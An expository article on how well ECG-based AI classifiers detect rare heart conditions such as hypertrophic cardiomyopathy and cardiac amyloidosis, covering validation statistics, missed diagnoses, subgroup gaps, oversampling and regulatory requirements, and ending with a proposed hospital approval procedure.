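Classifiers for rare conditions are often tested on few patients with the disease. *Novel three‐dimensional ECG algorithm for reliable screening for cardiac amyloidosis* reports a sensitivity of 79% in a validation group that included 33 patients with the disease, which means the algorithm found 26 of them. The confidence interval for that sensitivity runs from 61% to 91%.

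Artificial test cases cannot narrow these intervals, because the uncertainty comes from which patients happened to be in the test. If one patient in five has an unusual form of the disease, a group of ten patients will include nobody with that form about 11% of the time. SMOTE could turn such a group into 1,000 test cases, but none would show whether the program misses the unusual form.

### Viz HCM, an authorised program

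Viz HCM, made by the American company Viz.ai, detects signs of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy in ordinary 12-lead ECGs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it in 2023. According to the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Viz HCM*, its developers trained and checked it on 831,329 ECGs from 301,106 people, about 1.5% of whom had the condition.

The main test used past ECGs from three hospitals in Massachusetts. The program found 199 of the 291 people with the condition and missed 92. It also flagged 25 of the 2,905 people without it. Sensitivity was 68.4% (95% confidence interval 62.8% to 73.5%) and specificity was 99.1%. At a prevalence of 1 in 500, the positive predictive value would be 13.7%. Among 100,000 people at that prevalence, the program would find about 137 of the 200 patients, miss about 63 and wrongly flag about 860 people without the condition.

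These figures partly depend on how well doctors had already diagnosed the patients. One cardiologist reviewed each person's chart and any heart images. People without images counted as free of the condition if their chart did not mention it, so some of the 2,905 may have had it without being diagnosed. A few of the 25 false alarms may therefore have been correct, and any undiagnosed patients the program missed were not counted as missed diagnoses.

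The FDA names a false negative as the main risk, but calls the specificity "sufficiently high to address the risk of false negatives". Specificity describes only people without the condition, so it cannot address that risk. The labelling offers some protection, since it states that doctors should not use the program to rule out the condition.

A later test at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles found a lower sensitivity. Park, Kermanshahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for the Detection of Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy From Standard Electrocardiogram*, ran the program on ECGs from 150 patients whose diagnosis had been confirmed by magnetic resonance imaging. The program detected the condition in 87 of them, or 58% (50.0% to 65.6%). Some of the researchers work for Viz.ai.

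The program flagged none of the 83 people in the comparison group, so the paper reports a positive predictive value of 100%. But a program with a false positive rate of 4.4% could also flag none of 83 people. At that rate and a prevalence of 1 in 500, the positive predictive value would be 2.6%.

### Viz HCM in routine use

Two studies followed the program in everyday care, where its flags could lead to new diagnoses. In the first, Cleveland Clinic ran it on the first ECG of 45,873 consecutive adults without pacemakers, starting in February 2024. Cleveland Clinic's *AI-Enhanced ECG Analysis Shows Strong Accuracy in Detecting Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy* reports that the program flagged 1,265 people. Of these, 511 already had a diagnosis, 63 were newly diagnosed, and doctors found no evidence of the condition in the other 691.

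When patients who already had a diagnosis are counted, 45% of the flags were correct. Of the 754 people flagged without an earlier diagnosis, 63 were newly diagnosed, which is about 8%, or one in 12. This second rate is the relevant one for finding undiagnosed people, and it seems high enough to justify following up a flag with a heart ultrasound.

The study could not measure missed diagnoses because only people flagged at the lowest threshold could count as patients. Cleveland Clinic therefore reports a sensitivity of 100% at that threshold, "based on the study design". If the true sensitivity was 68%, as in the main test, the 574 patients found would imply about 265 more among the people who were not flagged, or about 416 more if it was 58%. Many of them could already have had a diagnosis on record, so searching the records for known patients with unflagged ECGs would have given a first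 estimate with little effort.

Love and colleagues ran the second study at five American health systems in 2023. Chen, Huang and Hou (2026) report in *Translational maturity of artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography varies across cardiovascular diseases* that the program raised 4,348 alerts from 145,848 ECGs. Users viewed 69% of the alerts, and the researchers enrolled 217 people, 17 of whom received a new diagnosis. The median time from the ECG to imaging that indicated the condition was 7.5 days. Few of the roughly 3,000 viewed alerts led to enrolment, so 17 is the minimum number of new diagnoses.

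Chen and colleagues consider screening for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy one of the more advanced uses of ECG classifiers, but they found no study showing that it prevents sudden deaths or improves long-term health. There is even less evidence for oversampling. Intharah and colleagues found no study that compared decisions made with and without a SMOTE-trained model.

### Cardiac amyloidosis

For cardiac amyloidosis, Chen and colleagues found no prospective study of an ECG-only program in clinical use. The retrospective results vary widely with the people tested. In the review by Jamileh and colleagues, ROC-AUC ranges from 0.97 at one academic centre to 0.55, barely better than guessing, among patients with a severely narrowed aortic valve.

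*Impact of Case and Control Selection on Training Artificial Intelligence Screening* gives enough detail to estimate how many patients its program missed. At the threshold with the highest Youden's J, the program had a sensitivity of 60.9%, a specificity of 71.8% and a positive predictive value of 1.8%. The 57% to 65% confidence interval for sensitivity implies roughly 600 real cases. Together, the three rates imply that about 84 of every 10,000 people had the disease.

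| Per 10,000 people | Highest Youden's J | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | about 2,850 | 275 |
| Patients found, of 84 | 51 | 18 |
| Patients missed | 33 | 66 |
| Positive predictive value | 1.8% | 6.5% |

The stricter threshold makes follow-up with heart ultrasound far more practical, but its sensitivity is only about 21%. A hospital could still decide to use it, since the 18 patients might otherwise wait a long time for a diagnosis. But the hospital should not tell the other 9,725 people that they do not have amyloidosis.

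### When the ECG looks normal

A program that reads only the ECG will tend to miss patients whose ECG shows few signs of disease. Guler (2026), in *Evaluation of artificial intelligence-based electrocardiogram analysis tools in patients with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy*, used a program to calculate the probability of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy from the ECGs of 681 people known to have it. Only 41.2% scored above 50%, so a 50% threshold would have missed about 400 people. Scores were lower in people whose ECG looked normal.

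A program can miss the common form of a disease more often than an unusual one. Hypertrophic cardiomyopathy most often thickens the wall between the ventricles, but sometimes it mainly thickens the tip of the heart. In the Los Angeles study, the program found only 59 of the 114 patients with the common form, but 24 of the 29 whose thickening was mainly at the tip. A developer therefore has to measure sensitivity for each form.

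The result can also change from one recording to the next. In the study by Park and colleagues, the program flagged 28 patients at least a year before their scan but missed 8 of them on the ECG closest to the scan. Repeating the ECG could find some patients whom a single recording misses, but each repeat also gives healthy people another chance of a false alarm. For Brugada syndrome, Saleh and colleagues suggest using such programs with 24-hour recordings from all twelve leads.

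### Groups with more missed diagnoses

In the main test of Viz HCM, the program found 75.0% of the men with the condition and 61.2% of the women. The difference of 14 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 24, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. In Los Angeles, the program found 63 of 96 men (66%) and 24 of 54 women (44%). (The paper's text gives "correct detection" as 72% against 52%, but these are the shares of men among the patients found and missed.) The difference was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for age, race, wall thickness and form of the disease. These factors may help explain the gap, but adjusting for them does not change how many women the program misses.

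Sensitivity also differed between hospitals, from 73.9% at one of the Boston hospitals to 57.5% in Salem. The test had too few cases from smaller groups to detect a problem. The program found 20 of the 31 Black patients with the condition, and the interval for sensitivity runs from 47% to 79%. The test included no American Indian patients with the condition.

Amyloidosis programs show similar gaps. Chen and colleagues report that the Mayo Clinic program had an ROC-AUC of 0.84 in later patients overall but only 0.66 in Hispanic patients. Another program had a sensitivity of 80.7% overall and 68.4% in people without symptoms, who are most likely to benefit from screening.

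Intharah and colleagues found five health studies that compared differences between groups with and without oversampling. Four found no harm and smaller differences after oversampling, and one found mixed effects. Intharah and colleagues consider it unsettled whether oversampling widens or narrows such gaps, partly because it may distort probabilities more in one group than in another.

Ordinary SMOTE adds no new women to the training data, so a narrower gap in sensitivity between groups could come from the shift in operating point. As a program reports the condition more readily, sensitivity approaches 100% in every group and the gap shrinks. Lowering the threshold would have a similar effect.

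Huang and colleagues tried to reduce such differences by training their network to predict age and sex from the ECG, and report consistent accuracy across age and sex groups. But their test set had about nine ECGs per rare diagnosis, too few to show this for any one rare condition.

### False reassurance

A negative result can do harm if it leads a doctor to stop looking for the condition. In *Advanced Diagnosis of Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy with AI-ECG and Differences Based on Ethnicity*, the Viz.ai program had a sensitivity of 67% for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy. Of the patients with a negative result, 31% had the condition, compared with more than half of the whole group. The paper warns doctors not to interpret a negative result as evidence that the condition is absent.

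A negative result is less reassuring when the patient's risk was already high. At the error rates from the main test, a negative result multiplies the odds of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy by about 0.32, which is (1 − 0.684) / 0.991. This lowers the risk from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 1,600 for someone from the general population, but only from 50% to 24% for someone whose symptoms and family history already suggest a 50% risk. A 24% risk is far too high to justify cancelling an ultrasound.

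There is little direct evidence on how often doctors make this mistake. Before authorisation, 16 clinicians tried Viz HCM in two scenarios, and all of them understood that they should not rely on it for a diagnosis, though this is harder to remember on a busy ward than in a test. In a simulated emergency department, Huang and colleagues' program raised cardiologists' accuracy from 77.3% to 84.0% and cut their reading time by about a third. But overall accuracy does not measure how often a cardiologist abandoned a correct suspicion because the program's result contradicted it.

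A hospital can reduce the risk by displaying nothing when the program does not flag an ECG, because a message such as "no sign of cardiomyopathy" could lead a doctor to rule out the condition based on that result.

### Alerts that nobody follows up

Alarm fatigue is the tendency to ignore alarms after too many false ones. In the study by Love and colleagues, users did not view 31% of the alerts, or about 1,350. It is unclear from the published summaries whether fatigue was the reason. A patient whose alert goes unread is left without a diagnosis, just like a patient the program misses.

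If doctors are equally likely to view alerts for people with and without the condition, the share of patients whose alerts are viewed is the sensitivity multiplied by the viewing rate. With a sensitivity of 68.4% and a viewing rate of 69%, doctors would see alerts for only 47% of patients with the condition. Among 100,000 people, 200 of whom have the condition, the number missed would rise from 63 to about 106. This estimate excludes patients whose doctor reads the alert but takes no action.

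EMJ's *AI-Enabled ECG Helps Identify Undiagnosed Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy* reports that changing the threshold during the study nearly halved the share of ECGs flagged, without lowering the share of reviewed alerts that led to enrolment. If each alert has the same chance of leading to enrolment, half as many alerts will lead to about half as many enrolments, unless doctors review a much larger share of them. EMJ nevertheless presents the change as fewer alerts for the same yield. The change may still have been sensible, since it nearly halved the work.

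### Scoring for limited tests: Chagas disease

In the 2025 George B. Moody PhysioNet Challenge, an annual competition in analysing medical signals, teams wrote programs to detect Chagas disease. This parasitic infection, found mainly in Latin America, can damage the heart years later. A blood test can confirm the infection, but many places cannot test everyone at risk. To reflect this limit, each program ranked patients by their probability of infection and was scored on the share of all infected patients who appeared in the top 5%.

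Suppose a clinic serves 10,000 people, 200 of whom are infected, and can run 500 blood tests. Choosing people at random would find about 10 infected patients, a score of 0.05. A program with a score of 0.40 would find 80 and miss 120. The score is the fraction of infected patients found at a given testing capacity, so subtracting it from 1 gives the fraction missed.

Every program gets the same number of flags, so only a better ranking can raise this score. The 5% limit is specific to the competition, and a hospital with a different capacity would need to recalculate the score. If more than 5% of people are infected, even a perfect program cannot score 1.

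The training data also had weaknesses that would matter in a clinic. Most labels came from patients' own reports. Patients with positive blood tests came from a smaller archive and people presumed uninfected came from a European one, so a program could learn to recognise the archive instead of the disease.

### What guidelines and regulators ask for

TRIPOD+AI is a checklist for reporting clinical prediction models, including those built with machine learning. According to Intharah and colleagues, under item 13, researchers who used a method for class imbalance should state why and how they used it, and report any recalibration afterwards. This information would help readers recognise many of the problems with oversampling, but a study can report all of it and still have a poor model.

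The FDA sets binding conditions, called special controls, for programs of the same type as Viz HCM. The test data must be real-world, representative of the population and independent of the training data. They must come from at least three geographically diverse sites that did not contribute to training, and include enough cases from important groups to estimate performance in each. The developer must report results by site, demographic group and recording equipment. The controls do not restrict oversampling of the training data, but synthetic cases generated by SMOTE are unlikely to count as real-world test data.

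The agency may not interpret these conditions strictly. Two of the three test sites for Viz HCM were in the Boston area and the third was in nearby Salem, so they were "geographically diverse" only in a loose sense.

The EU AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an outside body's assessment before sale. Article 10 requires the training, validation and test data for such systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the people the system will be used on. The Act does not forbid oversampling or set a minimum number of real cases, but a test set in which half the patients are artificial would be hard to defend as representative.

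### A procedure for approval

The procedure below gives a hospital a number of missed diagnoses at which to refuse a program, which none of these rules does. The example is hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, with a prevalence of 1 in 500 and 100,000 people tested a year. The limits are illustrative, and a hospital should set its own before it sees any results.

1. Write down who will be tested, how many flagged people the hospital can follow up and the lowest acceptable sensitivity, here 70%.

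2. Test the finished program on real patients only, none of whom contributed to its training. Use at least three hospitals, and include patients whose ECG looks normal.

3. Require at least 100 patients with the condition, and a 95% confidence interval that lies entirely above 70%. With exactly 100 patients, the program has to find at least 80. Viz HCM would have failed this requirement in its main test, so a hospital that still wanted it would have to accept a lower limit openly. Report men and women separately, though with 50 of each the margins are about 11 points either way, enough to reveal only a large gap.

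4. Run a silent trial, in which the program processes every new ECG but the treating doctors do not see its output. This shows how many people it flags each week and how often it fails on the hospital's own recordings. It is a poor test of sensitivity, since most of the roughly 200 patients in a year's ECGs may be undiagnosed. A cardiologist outside the treating team should review the flags promptly, because withholding a warning about a dangerous condition would be hard to justify.

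5. Examine some of the people whom the program cleared. A random sample of 1,000 would include no missed patient about half the time, if the program misses 63 in a year. It is better to sample more heavily just below the threshold. Suppose the hospital offers an ultrasound to 500 of the 5,000 highest-scoring people below the threshold and finds 4 patients. That suggests about 40 missed patients in this group. If it also examines 500 of the remaining 94,000 and finds none, the rule of three still allows about 560 missed patients there, more than the total expected in the whole population. The hospital therefore also needs to search its records for patients who already have the diagnosis, and for people who receive it over the next year or two, and check whether the program had flagged their ECGs.

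6. Set a rule for withdrawal before the program goes live. Patients with a known diagnosis will keep having ECGs for other reasons, and the hospital can count how many the program flags. If it normally flags 80% of them, it should miss about 10 in every 50. The hospital could switch it off if it misses 17 or more. That would happen by chance only about 1.4% of the time while sensitivity remains at 80%, and about 84% of the time if sensitivity has fallen to 60%. The hospital should also repeat the test after any change to the program or the ECG machines, and stop sending alerts if doctors are not reading them.
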